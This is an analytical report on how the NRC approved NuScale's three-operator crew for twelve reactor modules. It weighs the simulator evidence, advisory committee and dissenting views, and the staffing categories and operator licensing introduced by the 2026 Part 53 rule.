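The staff therefore relied on both training and features of NuScale's design. At a large plant, the STA typically works out the state of each safety function from several separate instruments. NuScale's system does this continuously, alerts the crew when there is a problem with a function and directs them to the right procedure. A prominent notice also appears when they should consider declaring an emergency. The staff judged that the displays did much of the STA's checking and that the second SRO could provide the advice.

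The NRC staff also relied on a narrow definition of "accident assessment", which the Commission's 1985 policy described as deciding on immediate actions during an event. NuScale's crew had no immediate actions to take in any event analysed, so the staff concluded that this reason for having a shift technical advisor (STA) did not apply. The plan therefore doesn't require anyone on shift to have the technical degree or professional engineer's licence that an STA must have. For a problem outside their training and procedures, the crew would call an engineer. However, they would have to realise they needed help before calling, and an adviser in the plant might notice a mistake before they did.

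### The Advisory Committee's reservations

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the plan in a letter dated 21 May 2021, five days before the final approval. Its members had seen a demonstration of the simulator in 2019. They thought that passive cooling, simple shutdown, better displays and successful tests together justified using a crew of three and removing the STA.

They also called the plan a major departure from decades of regulation and warned that it could set a "strong precedent". The NRC staff expected other developers to follow. They told the Commissioners that they would use similar criteria for later requests to drop the STA, but would judge each design separately. Under the NRC guidance for Part 53, an applicant's staffing plan must also explain how the crew will get engineering expertise in all plant conditions.

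The Committee recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the crew while the first plant started up and rose to full power, and until there was enough experience with several modules running. Surprises are most likely in the first months, and adding one person for that time would cost little compared with building the plant. But the staff did not make this a condition of the approval, so it is left to the first applicant and its reviewers to take up.

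The Committee's second recommendation was for training drills in which the displays failed partially and confusingly, as well as completely, because it feared that computer-guided operation could make crews overconfident. Operators will notice a blank screen, but if eleven modules show correct readings and the twelfth shows an old one, they may have no reason to doubt it. Undetected errors like this matter more at a plant where the displays have taken over some of an adviser's work.

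The Committee also listed issues to examine when someone applied to build a plant, including the effect of any power increase, how well the simulator matched the finished control room, and whether each module's protection and safety displays were independent. Independence matters because the argument for a small crew assumes that one fault will not disable the safety systems of several modules at once.

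### Dennis Bley on the independent adviser

Committee member Dennis Bley agreed with the decision but wrote a separate paper, *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, about what the plant would lose without an STA. He called his position "narrow agreement" that applied only to NuScale's systems and practices. He thought the staff had dealt well with education and workload, but not with independent observation by someone who watches without taking part and may notice that the crew has misunderstood the situation.

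Bley's view came partly from incident reports from US nuclear navy ships. In many of them, senior officers who were only watching gave hints that helped the crew solve the problem. When those officers took over the controls, things often went badly wrong. On this view, an adviser is valuable because they have no controls to work and no orders to give, but the second SRO in NuScale's crew of three does have controls to work.

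A fire at the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant in 2010 is evidence that good training can create false expectations. An electrical fault was almost impossible to diagnose in its first seconds, and seven existing problems made it harder to manage. The operators did not recognise that the reactor was cooling too fast. They said that the event resembled one they had practised in the simulator. The training department had also given them wrong information about what would happen when they reset a relay. Bley did not claim that an independent observer would have prevented the trouble, and reports on such events rarely allow that conclusion.

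There is also some experimental evidence. Researchers at the Halden Project, an international reactor research programme, compared three places for the STA to work:

| Where the STA worked | Did researchers see groupthink? |
|---|---|
| At the same desk as the SRO | Yes |
| At the next desk, with separate displays | Yes |
| In another room, with displays | No |

*Groupthink* here means that a crew settles on a shared view and stops looking for evidence against it. STAs were better independent observers when they worked from another room, but the crews preferred having them in the control room, where the SRO often used them as an extra operator.

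NRC staff gave the result little weight because the groupthink had done no harm in the experiment. Bley answered that this was luck, and compared the staff's reasoning to that of engineers before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, who were reassured when seals eroded without failing completely. Bley's argument is stronger, because a handful of simulator runs without harm is weak evidence about rare accidents. But the experiment compared locations for an STA and did not test a crew without one, so it is only indirectly relevant to NuScale. If an adviser at the next desk loses independence, an SRO who is working the controls probably has even less.

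Bley still accepted NuScale's plan because operators learn to shut down a troublesome module, leave it to cool passively and turn to the others, even if they do not know what went wrong. A plant without this option would need a better substitute for the STA, although Bley thought the observer could have another title and work outside the control room. The shutdown option is a stronger defence of the plan than the count of reassigned tasks, provided that the crew is willing to shut down a module early and the passive cooling works.

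### What the NRC approved

The NRC approved a technical basis that a future plant owner could use to request an exemption, but it did not permit any plant to run with three operators. The owner would still have to show that its design met the conditions, set up a training programme and obtain the exemptions. The approval saves the owner from proving from the beginning that three people can run twelve modules.

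It also did not change the number of operators required by the rule for NuScale's certified design. The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) traces that number to a 2015 letter in which NuScale proposed six licensed operators for up to twelve modules. The 2016 test supported the proposal, and NuScale included the proposal in its application for certification. The final rule still required six operators when it was published in January 2023, about 20 months after the NRC approved the smaller crew.

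*Appendix G to Part 52* of the Code of Federal Regulations replaces the large-reactor staffing table for anyone who uses the certified twelve-module design. The plant needs three senior operators and three operators on each shift when any module is operating, and one senior operator and two operators when none is. The regulations also require three licensed people in the control room area while a module is running, whereas the later plan would let one of its three leave.

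An owner of the certified design could therefore use six operators without an exemption from the staffing table, or ask for an exemption to use three.

### The larger US460 design

NuScale then designed a different plant, the US460, with up to six modules. Each produces 250 MW of heat and about 77 MW of electricity, compared with 160 MW and 50 MW in the certified design. With six modules, the plant produces 1,500 MW of heat, less than the earlier plant's 1,920 MW. The NRC approved the US460 design on 29 May 2025 (*Standard Design Approval for the NuScale Power Company, LLC US460 Power Plant*, 2025).

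The proposed crew is again two SROs and one RO. NuScale's *Human Factors Engineering Staffing and Qualification Results Summary Report* (2022) bases this on the 2019 test of twelve smaller modules. The company expected the operators' tasks to be much the same in the new design and planned to confirm this later. NRC staff reviewed the October 2023 version of the application and accepted the 2019 results because six modules should make less work than twelve. They concluded that the test could support an exemption request, subject to the conditions set in 2021.

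The new design also has no important human actions. Because of NuScale's changes, the two earlier actions no longer affected overall risk enough to qualify. One change added narrow sections to certain pipes so that a break would release less water. According to the Advisory Committee's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), operators no longer need to add water when such a break occurs outside the containment. The calculated chance of core damage rose slightly, but the chance of a large radioactive release fell considerably.

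With half as many modules and fewer urgent jobs, the crew might have too little to do. NRC staff acknowledged that bored operators can turn to paperwork and be slow to notice a change. They accepted this risk because one operator's main job is to monitor the plant, alarms signal changes, and nobody has to act quickly. These conditions are a good answer for safety in the first hours of an accident, but they make some inattention acceptable rather than preventing it.

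The US460 requires less of its operators than the earlier design, which strengthens the evidence that three are enough. However, the crews in the 2019 test worked with a simulation of different modules, so their results are weaker evidence for the US460. The new control room has not yet had a full test, which a plant must pass before it can operate, if necessary after correcting any failures. If the test shows that three operators are too few, NuScale's process allows the number to be changed.

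The rule for the certified design does not cover the US460, so its owner cannot rely on that rule to use a six-operator crew. Without an exemption, the general staffing rule would apply, requiring a licensed operator at the controls for each of the six fuelled modules.

### Has anyone used the plan?

No US plant had used the three-operator plan when the NRC approved the US460. Utility Dive reported at the time that NuScale had no customer with a binding commitment but hoped for a firm order by the end of 2025. NuScale's main US project, a six-module plant in Idaho for a group of Utah utilities, had collapsed in November 2023 as the expected price of power rose and too few utilities signed up.

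Anyone who wanted to build a US460 still had to apply for a permit or licence, which the NRC said could take 30 months or more. At that pace, an application filed on the day of the design approval would still be under review in December 2026. A presidential order of May 2025 called for decisions within 18 months, which would have allowed an answer to such an application by late November 2026, but NuScale did not yet have a customer to file one. The NRC is therefore unlikely to have granted anyone an exemption to use the plan, although an applicant may have started preparing a request. No crew of three has yet run a commercial NuScale plant, so the case for the plan still depends on analysis and the simulator.

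## How strong is the evidence that small crews can cope?

Both three-person crews passed all three of NuScale's official scenarios in 2019, for six successes in six runs. A crew that almost never fails would produce that result, but a crew that fails nearly four runs in ten would also pass all six one time in twenty.

### What six successes can show

Suppose every run carries the same chance p of failure, and no run affects another. The chance of six successes in a row is then (1 − p)⁶. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

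p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

However, only two crews completed the six runs, and a good crew is likely to do well in all three of its scenarios. If each crew counts as one result, the exponent becomes 1/2 and the limit rises to 78%. The same crews also passed the 2016 scenarios in the six runs of the readiness check. Adding those runs lowers the limit to 22%, but only if all twelve runs count as independent.

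| What counts as one result | Successes | Highest failure rate left open |
|---|---|---|
| A crew | 2 of 2 | 78% |
| An official run | 6 of 6 | 39% |
| An official or readiness run | 12 of 12 | 22% |

These figures are the author's calculations, not NuScale's or the NRC's. They are upper limits on how often a crew would fail, so the true rate could be well below 39%. NuScale would have needed 59 independent runs without a failure to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

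NuScale's risk analysts assumed a much lower rate of operator failure. Doug Bowman, the company's supervisor of plant operations, described their method at a January 2019 meeting (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards NuScale Subcommittee*, 2019). As he understood it, the analysts gave the first operator action in a sequence of events a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the second a one-in-a-hundred chance, and so on until failure was certain. Confirming the one-in-a-thousand figure by simulator alone would take 2,995 runs without a failure. Dennis Bley, who co-chaired the meeting, asked for a less simplistic treatment before the first plant loads fuel.

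Counting only passes and failures leaves out how much time a crew had to spare. In the readiness check, the slower crew took 15 of the 56 minutes allowed to get water into the module, which is more reassuring than if it had taken 55. But that margin was measured on one simple task, and it is little help in estimating how likely a crew is to misread an unfamiliar event.

### Why the arithmetic may be too harsh

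Using the formula means assuming that the scenarios are representative of what a crew will meet, but NuScale deliberately picked hard ones. For the 2016 test, it looked for stressful or risky tasks that operators could not drop, such as responding to fires and medical emergencies. Bowman compared the resulting scenarios to two or three operator licensing exams combined. A crew that failed 39% of runs like these would presumably fail a much smaller share of ordinary upsets.

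The strength of this evidence depends on whether operators could face a heavier workload than the one tested. NuScale first wrote that the workload in its test scenarios "bounds" what operators should expect. When the NRC asked how, NuScale changed the claim to "representative of the highest-workload conditions the operators might face". The new claim is significantly weaker because a crew that passes a sample of the hard cases might still fail in one that wasn't tested. NuScale's own experts had also decided which tasks counted as stressful.

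The more important reply is that the safety claim rests mostly on the design, because a crew's mistake matters only if the plant needs the crew to act. If, for illustration, each module had an event requiring operator action once in 100,000 years, a twelve-module plant would have one about every 8,300 years. An event would go unhandled about once in 21,000 years if crews failed 39% of the time, and about once in 8 million years if they failed one time in a thousand. The rarity of these events gives a lot of protection even with a poor crew, but the quality of the crew still changes the rate of unhandled events by a factor of nearly 400.

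NuScale argues that extra operators would not help with the two important human actions. This is convincing for carrying out the actions, but less so for noticing that they are needed, where another operator could help.

### A company testing its own plan

NuScale wrote the scenarios, trained the crews, set the pass marks and scored the results, and it had a commercial interest in a small crew. Bowman said that whenever an engineer proposed solving a problem with an operator action, NuScale's operations group sent it back and asked for a solution without one. That is good engineering practice, but the same group also led the human-factors work.

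NRC staff observed the two staffing tests and attended two of the seven weeks of the larger 2018 trial. This independent checking makes it unlikely that NuScale misreported what the crews did. It offers less protection against problems that neither NuScale nor the NRC thought to test for, because the NRC did not write its own scenarios.

The choice of participants was a bigger weakness in 2016 than in 2019. In the NRC meeting, committee member Gordon Skillman asked why anyone should think the 2016 crews represented a future owner's operators. Tim Tovar, NuScale's manager of plant operations, answered that this had not been the aim, and agreed when Skillman called the test a proof of principle. There is also some doubt about the size of the 2016 crews, because Bowman described two crews of five, while NuScale's staffing report lists six positions in each. This discrepancy doesn't affect the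 2019 results, but it makes the comparison of six operators with three less exact than it sounds.

The 2018 trial, which supplied the 2019 participants, provided better evidence. NuScale recruited participants mostly from outside the company and trained them for five and a half months. It dismissed two trainees and others left for different jobs, so those who finished were a somewhat selected group, as licensed operators are.

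The trial had 24 runs and produced about 8,000 data points. NuScale recorded 32 problems with the displays, procedures or other parts of the design. It put nine in the second-highest category and 23 in the third, but none in the top category, which is reserved for threats to safety.

All six people who took the 2019 test therefore knew the design well. NuScale defended this by saying that training newcomers would have added up to five months. Familiarity alone is not a serious objection, because real operators will know their plant too. But NuScale had changed the displays and procedures in response to comments from the 2018 crews, and then tested the changes on people from those same crews. The changes may work less well for operators who didn't ask for them. NuScale could have checked this by testing a third crew trained from the beginning on the finished design.

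Bley's complaint was instead about the NRC's review. He said the draft safety evaluation covered only process, and he could not find an explanation of how a minimum crew actually controls twelve reactors. He had gained confidence from visiting the simulator in 2015, where he saw how the displays drew attention to a module with a problem and how easily an operator could put it into passive cooling. His criticism is fair, because readers need to know why the arrangement works as well as that it was tested by an accepted method, which makes the result more credible.

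### When the third operator is away

All three operators were in the simulator when each scenario began, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. NuScale told the NRC that starting with someone outside would mainly have tested whether the others could call that person back, and that other parts of the programme had already covered communication.

The NRC accepted this because two people can perform either important action. But that reasoning leaves out how the crew divides its work. In NuScale's arrangement, one operator mainly watches all twelve modules while others carry out particular tasks. With only two people in the room, the operator at the controls may have to stop watching to work through a procedure. The supervisor can take over the watching, but also has to direct the response and decide whether to declare an emergency.

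The time before the third person returns is therefore important. NuScale's internal document on control room conduct gave an expected return time, and the NRC asked the company to include it in the staffing report along with several other assumptions. NuScale added a list of assumptions but left out the return time, so an owner can change it without automatically having to reassess the crew's workload. NuScale could easily test the effect of a delay by repeating its twelve-module scenario with one operator arriving 10 or 20 minutes late.

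### The diluted coolant problem

No one had built a NuScale plant, so the crews practised on a computer model, which could reproduce only the behaviour its makers knew about. The same limit applies to the safety analysis, including its most important finding for staffing, that no accident the plant must withstand requires operator action. A gap in that analysis became known in early 2020.

NuScale's reactor uses boron dissolved in the coolant to absorb neutrons and help limit the chain reaction. When the emergency cooling system activates, water boils in the core, and the steam condenses in the surrounding containment and flows back into the reactor vessel. Most of the boron stays in the core, so the returning water contains very little. This diluted water collects below the core and in the downcomer, the outer channel through which coolant flows down. If something pushed a large amount of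 it into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

NuScale's engineers identified dilution late in their process for listing the physical effects that matter in an accident. After members of the Advisory Committee raised the problem of dilution in the downcomer, the company filed an internal report on the error on 27 February 2020 and reworked its analyses. The three-operator test had taken place nine months before the report, so NuScale could not have based a test scenario on the error.

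Dr Lu, a staff reviewer at the NRC, was not satisfied with the new analyses and filed a formal dissent. The NRC's *Supervisor’s evaluation* gives both sides. Lu and the supervisor disagreed first about whether the reactor would stay shut down if no one intervened. Lu calculated that if only 95% of the borated fluid returned to the core, the chain reaction could restart after 9 hours with one control rod stuck, or after 20 hours with every rod inserted. Both times are well within the 72 hours for which the design is supposed to need no operator. The supervisor answered that experiments showed boron mixing thoroughly wherever the water boils, and that the reactor stayed shut down even in a deliberately pessimistic calculation.

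They also disagreed about what would happen if an operator added water. Lu estimated that injection through the pressuriser sprays could add 21 dollars of reactivity in 60 seconds. A dollar is the amount that takes a reactor from a steady chain reaction to one that can grow almost instantly. A shut-down core starts below the level needed for a steady chain reaction, so some of the 21 dollars would only bring it up to that level, but Lu still thought the surge could destroy the core. Lu estimated the frequency of core damage from such events at between about one in 30,000 and one in 3 million a year.

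The supervisor did not accept that these cases belonged in the main safety analysis. The normal system for adding water shuts off automatically when the level falls, and restarting it takes several deliberate steps. Future procedures would not tell an operator to restart it when that was dangerous, so doing so would be an error, and the rules for the main analysis do not require a designer to assume such an error. The NRC instead considered these errors in its review of the plant's risk analysis. Its researchers' hand calculations indicated that injecting water above the core might cause a power surge, but only in highly unlikely circumstances.

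The supervisor's answer follows the NRC's rules, but it shows a limit in the case for a small crew. "No operator action is required" means that the plant is safe if the crew does nothing, but it doesn't guarantee safety if the crew does something wrong. Requiring several deliberate steps helps prevent accidental actions, but it gives much less protection when operators act on a mistaken belief, as they did when they deliberately throttled the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island.

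The particular mistake is also an easy one to imagine. NuScale's two important human actions both add water, one through the normal supply to the reactor vessel and the other by flooding the containment. Bowman explained in the NRC meeting that the right choice depends on what has failed:

| Rare event | Which action works |
|---|---|
| Coolant escapes outside the containment | Either |
| Emergency cooling valves fail to open | Adding water to the reactor vessel |
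| Decay heat removal fails and the safety valves stay shut | Flooding the containment |

These are the same two systems Lu worried about. Adding water saves the core in one kind of accident but could move diluted water into it in another. The procedures are meant to tell the crew which kind of accident it faces, and a future owner still has to write the final versions. Bley warned in 2019, before this problem came up, that procedures nobody has run can contain dead ends. He had seen this at an existing plant. By then, NuScale had run most branches of its emergency procedures in the simulator and talked through the others.

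When NuScale suggested in May 2020 that operators would deal with certain small leaks, the NRC staff made it redo the analysis without assuming any help from operators. Even so, the episode weakens confidence that the list of dangerous situations was complete in 2019, and the case for three operators depends more on that list than on six simulator runs. It doesn't show that a fourth operator would be needed, because an extra person might question a bad decision or might share the misunderstanding behind it.

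### What other experiments add

NuScale's tests cannot separate the effect of crew size from everything else that changed between 2016 and 2019. An older experiment had a better design for that purpose. Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, reported work by the Halden Project and the NRC that varied the crew and the plant separately. A related conference paper, *Effects of advanced plant design features and control room staffing*, describes the arrangement:

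| | Conventional plant | Advanced plant with passive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Normal crew, reflecting the NRC staffing rule | Tested | Tested |
| Minimum crew | Tested | Tested |

The researchers used the same five types of accident for both plants, each of which a plant must be shown to withstand. This design meant they could test whether losing crew members does less harm when the plant relies on passive systems, which is the central claim of small-reactor developers. NuScale never compared crews of three and six using the same training, displays and scenarios.

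The Halden experiment still cannot establish how many operators a NuScale plant needs. The minimum crew was a different size in each plant, so a difference between the two minimum crews could come from the design or from the number of people. The experiment also tested plant type and crew size, not how many reactors one crew can supervise. The number of reactors per crew is the harder question for NuScale, because passive cooling does not reduce the number of modules an operator has to watch.

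Research on small reactors is much younger. One group ran a first simulator study in 2019, using a simplified model of a reactor that has its main components inside a single vessel. The group planned further experiments because basic questions, including minimum staffing and control room layout, were still open. *Staffing in small modular reactors* also treats staffing policy as unsettled, since the right crew depends on how a plant is run, its control room and its level of automation. A result from one design is therefore only a starting point for another.

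Decades of operation at existing plants are mostly evidence about crews with more people than the law requires, so they do not settle whether small crews can cope. Plant owners wrote the legal minimum into their operating conditions, but the NRC study of shift staffing found that typical crews at every plant surveyed were larger. The study also found that owners of similar reactors divided emergency duties very differently, which led to different activity in the control room, so two plants with the same design might need different crews.

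### Mistaking one module for another

A crew that runs several reactors can take the right action on the wrong reactor, an error that is impossible with only one. Before it received any small-reactor design for review, the NRC had commissioned NUREG/CR-7126, a study of the human-performance problems such plants might bring, and a companion guide for its reviewers. These documents identify problems to look for but do not measure how often they occur. Lauren Nist, an NRC human-factors reviewer, told the NRC meeting how the staff had used them to examine NuScale's design.

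NuScale's first defence against operators acting on the wrong module is clear, consistent labelling. The displays also show which operator has active control of each module, so two people should not unknowingly work on the same one. To move safety equipment from an ordinary workstation, an operator must turn a separate enabling switch in view of the supervisor. The switch does not work while a safety signal is present. If a module needs protection after the switch has been turned, its automatic system still puts the safety equipment in the right position.

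The automatic system is the strongest of these measures because it limits the harm after someone makes a mistake. The others only make the mistake less likely, and NuScale's tests were too short to show by how much. No operator in the 2019 runs worked on the wrong equipment, but an error that occurs once in a thousand actions would probably not appear in six runs.

The staff also looked at alarms, since one fault can set off many at once. In the 2018 runs they attended, they saw no flood of alarms that affected the crew, and NuScale's system ranked the alarms by importance. Committee member Jose March-Leuba asked whether the company would have to repeat its tests if it changed how the system grouped alarms. Bowman said the company would have to evaluate the change, and whether it repeated the tests would depend on the effect. That policy is reasonable, but it means some of the evidence for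 a small crew may not apply if the software changes.

### Long, quiet shifts

Long stretches of uneventful monitoring may be the hardest part of the job to test. Bowman said that the 2016 scenarios generally lasted less than two hours, so all six runs together took less than 12 hours. The people in the simulator also knew that something was about to go wrong. A plant's operators must cover 8,760 hours a year, and they will spend nearly all of that time watching modules that are working properly.

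People are poor at watching for rare signals. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. NuScale's displays supplement this kind of watching with alarms that alert the operator to a change, and when a module shuts down, dormant screens light up to show the state of its safety functions. These cues should quickly regain the attention of an operator whose mind has wandered, provided that the system identifies the change as a problem.

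How much a lapse matters depends on the event. In the accidents the plant must withstand, the crew could lose an hour without consequence. In the rare events that need an operator, the published time limits range from about 30 to about 90 minutes. The slower three-person crew took 15 minutes to add water when it was alert and expecting trouble. That would leave 15 minutes of a 30-minute limit for inattention, confusion or a colleague's absence.

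Distraction may be a greater danger than sleepiness. Bley pointed out that in many incident reports, people become absorbed in routine work and turn to the real problem too late. Bowman said he had seen this himself and that NuScale had included routine work in its scenarios. A two-hour test can show whether a crew will drop its paperwork when an alarm sounds, but not whether it will still do so after six months in which nearly every alarm turned out to be minor.

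The main safeguard against this problem is a programme that the future owner must set up to monitor operators' performance and correct any decline, but it will produce evidence only once the plant is running. Before then, NuScale or an independent laboratory could run full 12-hour shifts in the simulator, leaving most uneventful and introducing a fault without warning late in a few. Comparing crews of three with larger crews would show whether an extra person keeps the others alert.

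## What have other developers argued, and what does the 2026 rule allow?

NuScale had to justify a small crew under a rule written for large plants. The same rule produces odd results for other new reactors:

| Developer and reactor | Reactors at the plant | Heat from each | Licensed people on shift under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklo, Aurora (2020 application) | 1 | 4 MW | 4 |
| X-energy, Xe-100 | 4 | 200 MW | 5 |
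| TerraPower, Natrium | 1 | 840 MW | 4 |
| Kairos Power, Hermes | 1 | 35 MW | The staffing table does not cover test reactors |

The literal reading that gave thirteen for NuScale gives four people at the controls plus a senior reactor operator for the Xe-100. Natrium produces 210 times as much heat as the 2020 version of the Aurora, but the rule requires four people for each.

All four companies argue that their reactors will rely mainly on physics to stay safe in an accident. X-energy and Kairos use fuel particles with ceramic coatings that hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. TerraPower cools Natrium with liquid sodium, which needs no high pressure, and the reactor can lose its decay heat to the outside air. Oklo relied largely on the Aurora's small size. These are good reasons to expect operators to have few urgent tasks, but they do not determine how many people the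 crew needs.

Oklo applied for its licence in March 2020, and the NRC denied the application in January 2022. The agency cited gaps in the information about possible accidents and about which equipment mattered to safety, but did not cite staffing. However, a developer can make little progress on a staffing case while its accident analysis is incomplete, because reviewers need to know what can go wrong before they can decide whether anyone has to respond. Oklo was free to apply again, and it has since made the design much larger.

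TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy's first customer all chose a two-step route, with a construction permit first and an operating licence later. The NRC gave Kairos a construction permit for Hermes in December 2023. A construction permit is based on a preliminary design and does not approve operator staffing, which the NRC decides at the operating licence stage.

### A staffing plan instead of a table

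Part 53 has no staffing table, so a developer applying under it no longer needs an exemption from one. The NRC published the rule on 30 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, it took effect on 29 April and is optional. A developer can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52.

The NRC staff explained their reasons for new staffing rules in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021). They wanted fewer exemptions, and they thought some large-reactor requirements might be unnecessary for plants with very little radioactive material. They argued that a small hazard is the most reliable protection because it limits the harm from equipment failures, design mistakes, maintenance errors and attacks.

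The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) defines two classes of plant under Part 53. A **self-reliant-mitigation facility** passes five tests showing that it does not depend on people to control an accident. Any other plant is an **interaction-dependent-mitigation facility** and needs individually licensed ROs and SROs.

For an interaction-dependent plant, the applicant proposes the number, positions and qualifications of its operators in every mode of operation. It must support the proposal with human-factors analysis showing that the crew can maintain the plant's safety functions. NuScale did something similar, but the applicant no longer has to show that its crew is as good as a comparison crew that has never been used in practice.

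The staffing plan for a self-reliant plant has simpler requirements. Under the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026), the plant must have enough operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. The rule sets no minimum number of operators for either class of plant. The NRC approves the plan together with the operating licence, and the owner must then maintain the approved crew.

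Both kinds of applicant must also explain how they divide each safety function among people, automation, equipment and the reactor's physics. The NRC moved this analysis from guidance into the rule because, without a staffing table, reviewers need it to judge a proposed crew. Under a separate design requirement, staffing for a plant with several reactors must account for the number of reactors and the systems they share. The multi-module problem therefore remains under Part 53, but applicants can address the actual workload instead of counting reactors.

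The draft rule would also have required plans to state how many people did supporting work such as maintenance. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's main trade group, called this excessive, and the NRC agreed to ask only for positions and responsibilities. This concession seems sensible for routine maintenance, but it matters more for emergencies. NuScale assumed in its three-operator test that four unlicensed colleagues were elsewhere in the plant, and a plan that omits their number might not show a change in the licensed crew's workload.

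### The five tests

The tests appear in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). In plain terms, a plant qualifies if:

1. It meets the rule's safety criteria without relying on human action to control an event.
2. Its risk analysis shows that it meets the criteria for each analysed event without relying on human action to control it.
3. No function required for safety relies on a human action credited in the analysis.
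4. It responds to events using only features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that do not credibly need someone to operate them by hand when equipment fails.
5. The analysis finds no important human action needed for appropriate *defence in depth*, meaning independent layers of protection that make up for uncertainty about any one of them.

The safety criteria in the first test include a dose limit for the accidents used to design the plant's safety equipment. The eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) limits the dose to a person at the edge of the area the owner controls to 25 rem (250 millisieverts) in any two hours after a release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone, over the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. For other events, the plant must meet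 risk targets acceptable to the NRC.

The first three tests apply much the same criterion to three different analyses. This overlap is useful because one analysis may reveal a need for human action that another missed.

The fourth test is the most demanding because it covers errors of *commission* (doing the wrong thing) as well as errors of *omission* (failing to act). The conditions on NuScale's approval did not address errors of commission, such as adding water at the wrong time. Under Part 53, an applicant for the self-reliant class would have to show either that such an error is not credible or that it cannot disable the features the plant relies on. Much therefore depends on what "credible" means, but neither the rule's general definitions nor its staffing definitions include the word.

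**Automation.** One commenter wanted the fourth test to list digital software and controls among the acceptable protections. The NRC (2026) refused because it wanted highly robust protection against human error, such as inherent design features or specially engineered safeguards. Yet it told another commenter that applicants could meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method.

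These answers are consistent only if automation is allowed to carry out a safety function but software alone is doubtful protection against human error. For example, an automatic system that drops the control rods could help a plant pass, but a program that only tells an operator not to open a valve probably could not, unless something more robust also prevented the harm. The rule text does not make this distinction clearly, so the first applicants will have to settle it with the NRC.

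NEI suggested seven days without human help as a first layer of defence, and also proposed a 72-hour limit. It warned that few plants would pass a test with no time limit. The NRC refused to set a limit because it wanted each design to reach a defined end state without credited human action, however long that took. It considered later action to be outside the tests.

The NRC's approach is better in principle than a fixed limit, because 72 hours might be long enough for one design but end just before a problem develops in another. But the result then depends on how the end state is defined. For example, a reactor might cool to a steady temperature by the third day but need its water tank refilled on the tenth. The plant may pass if the end state is "cooling steadily on day three", but it fails if the end state is "cooling without any further supply of water".

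**Defence in depth.** The draft of the fifth test was stricter. One commenter thought it could require every layer of protection to work without people, which would be impractical. The NRC changed the wording so that the plant only has to avoid depending on important human actions, because it did not want to discourage designers from letting an operator provide extra protection.

### A small reactor that fails one test

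In a hypothetical 5 MW microreactor, control rods fall into the core when power is lost, and air rising through a duct then cools the vessel. The duct has dampers (movable plates) so that workers can close it for inspection.

| Test | What the designer shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety criteria | The calculated dose is 1 rem, with no credited human action | Pass |
| 2. Risk analysis | The plant meets the criteria without assuming that anyone intervenes | Pass |
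| 3. Safety functions | Gravity inserts the rods, air cools the vessel, and the fuel holds in the radioactive material | Pass |
| 4. Human error | A worker could leave the dampers shut and block the only cooling path | **Fail** |
| 5. Defence in depth | The analysis finds no important human action | Pass |

The second test deals with overall risk, so it can give a different result from the fourth. Suppose the designer estimates that workers would leave the dampers shut during an event only once in 100,000 years. The plant might then stay within its risk targets even if nobody ever opened them. But if the NRC considers the mistake credible, the plant still relies on a feature that a credible human error can disable.

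That one failure puts the plant in the interaction-dependent class. The owner must then employ individually licensed operators and support its proposed crew with human-factors analysis. The plant does not necessarily need more people, because Part 53 does not prescribe a fixed crew for either class.

The designer could remove the dampers, or fit solid stops that always leave a gap wide enough for the necessary air. Either change would protect the cooling path from the worker's mistake, but a warning on a screen would not, because the worker could ignore it. An automatic motor that opens the dampers might be an acceptable engineered protection, but the designer would have to show what happens if the motor, its power supply or its software fails.

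The owner must also make sure the plant still meets the tests after it opens. If the designer removed the dampers to qualify, a later owner could not put them back and still use the lighter operator rules.

### What a generally licensed operator does

**Generally licensed reactor operators** (GLROs) run self-reliant plants. Under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), the rule itself licenses anyone whose job may involve working the controls and who observes its restrictions, so a GLRO does not apply to the NRC for a personal licence. The licence covers only the plant or plants where the person is employed, and the NRC can suspend it for an individual.

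The company trains and tests its own GLROs. The NRC approves the training and examination programmes before the company uses them, and NRC staff may attend the exams. A trainee must work the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. A GLRO who fails a requalification exam must stop GLRO duties until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a retake. These requirements are in the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026).

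| | Individually licensed RO or SRO under Part 53 | GLRO |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | NRC decides on each person's application | The rule grants it with the job, subject to conditions |
| Initial exam | NRC approves each exam before use | NRC approves the exam programme |
| Full requalification exam | At least every 24 months | At intervals the company proposes |
| Renewal | Every six years | None |
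| Medical rules | Specific requirements for operators | No additional medical requirements |
| Practice on a simulator | Does not count towards maintaining proficiency | Can count |

A GLRO still has substantial duties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), a GLRO must be able to judge whether equipment is fit for service, control maintenance, keep radioactive releases within limits and shut down the reactor. In an emergency, the GLRO must evaluate the plant's condition, send out workers, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities. A GLRO can direct other GLROs, as an SRO directs ROs. A GLRO may also let the company break a licence condition in an emergency if that is necessary to protect the public.

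All licensed operators, at both self-reliant and interaction-dependent plants, must be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they work. The draft rule required this only at self-reliant plants. The NRC extended it after a commenter pointed out that operators at an interaction-dependent plant could otherwise be off site with no way to stop the reactor. The rule doesn't require operators at either class of plant to work in a particular place, but that alone doesn't settle whether a plant can safely have nobody on site.

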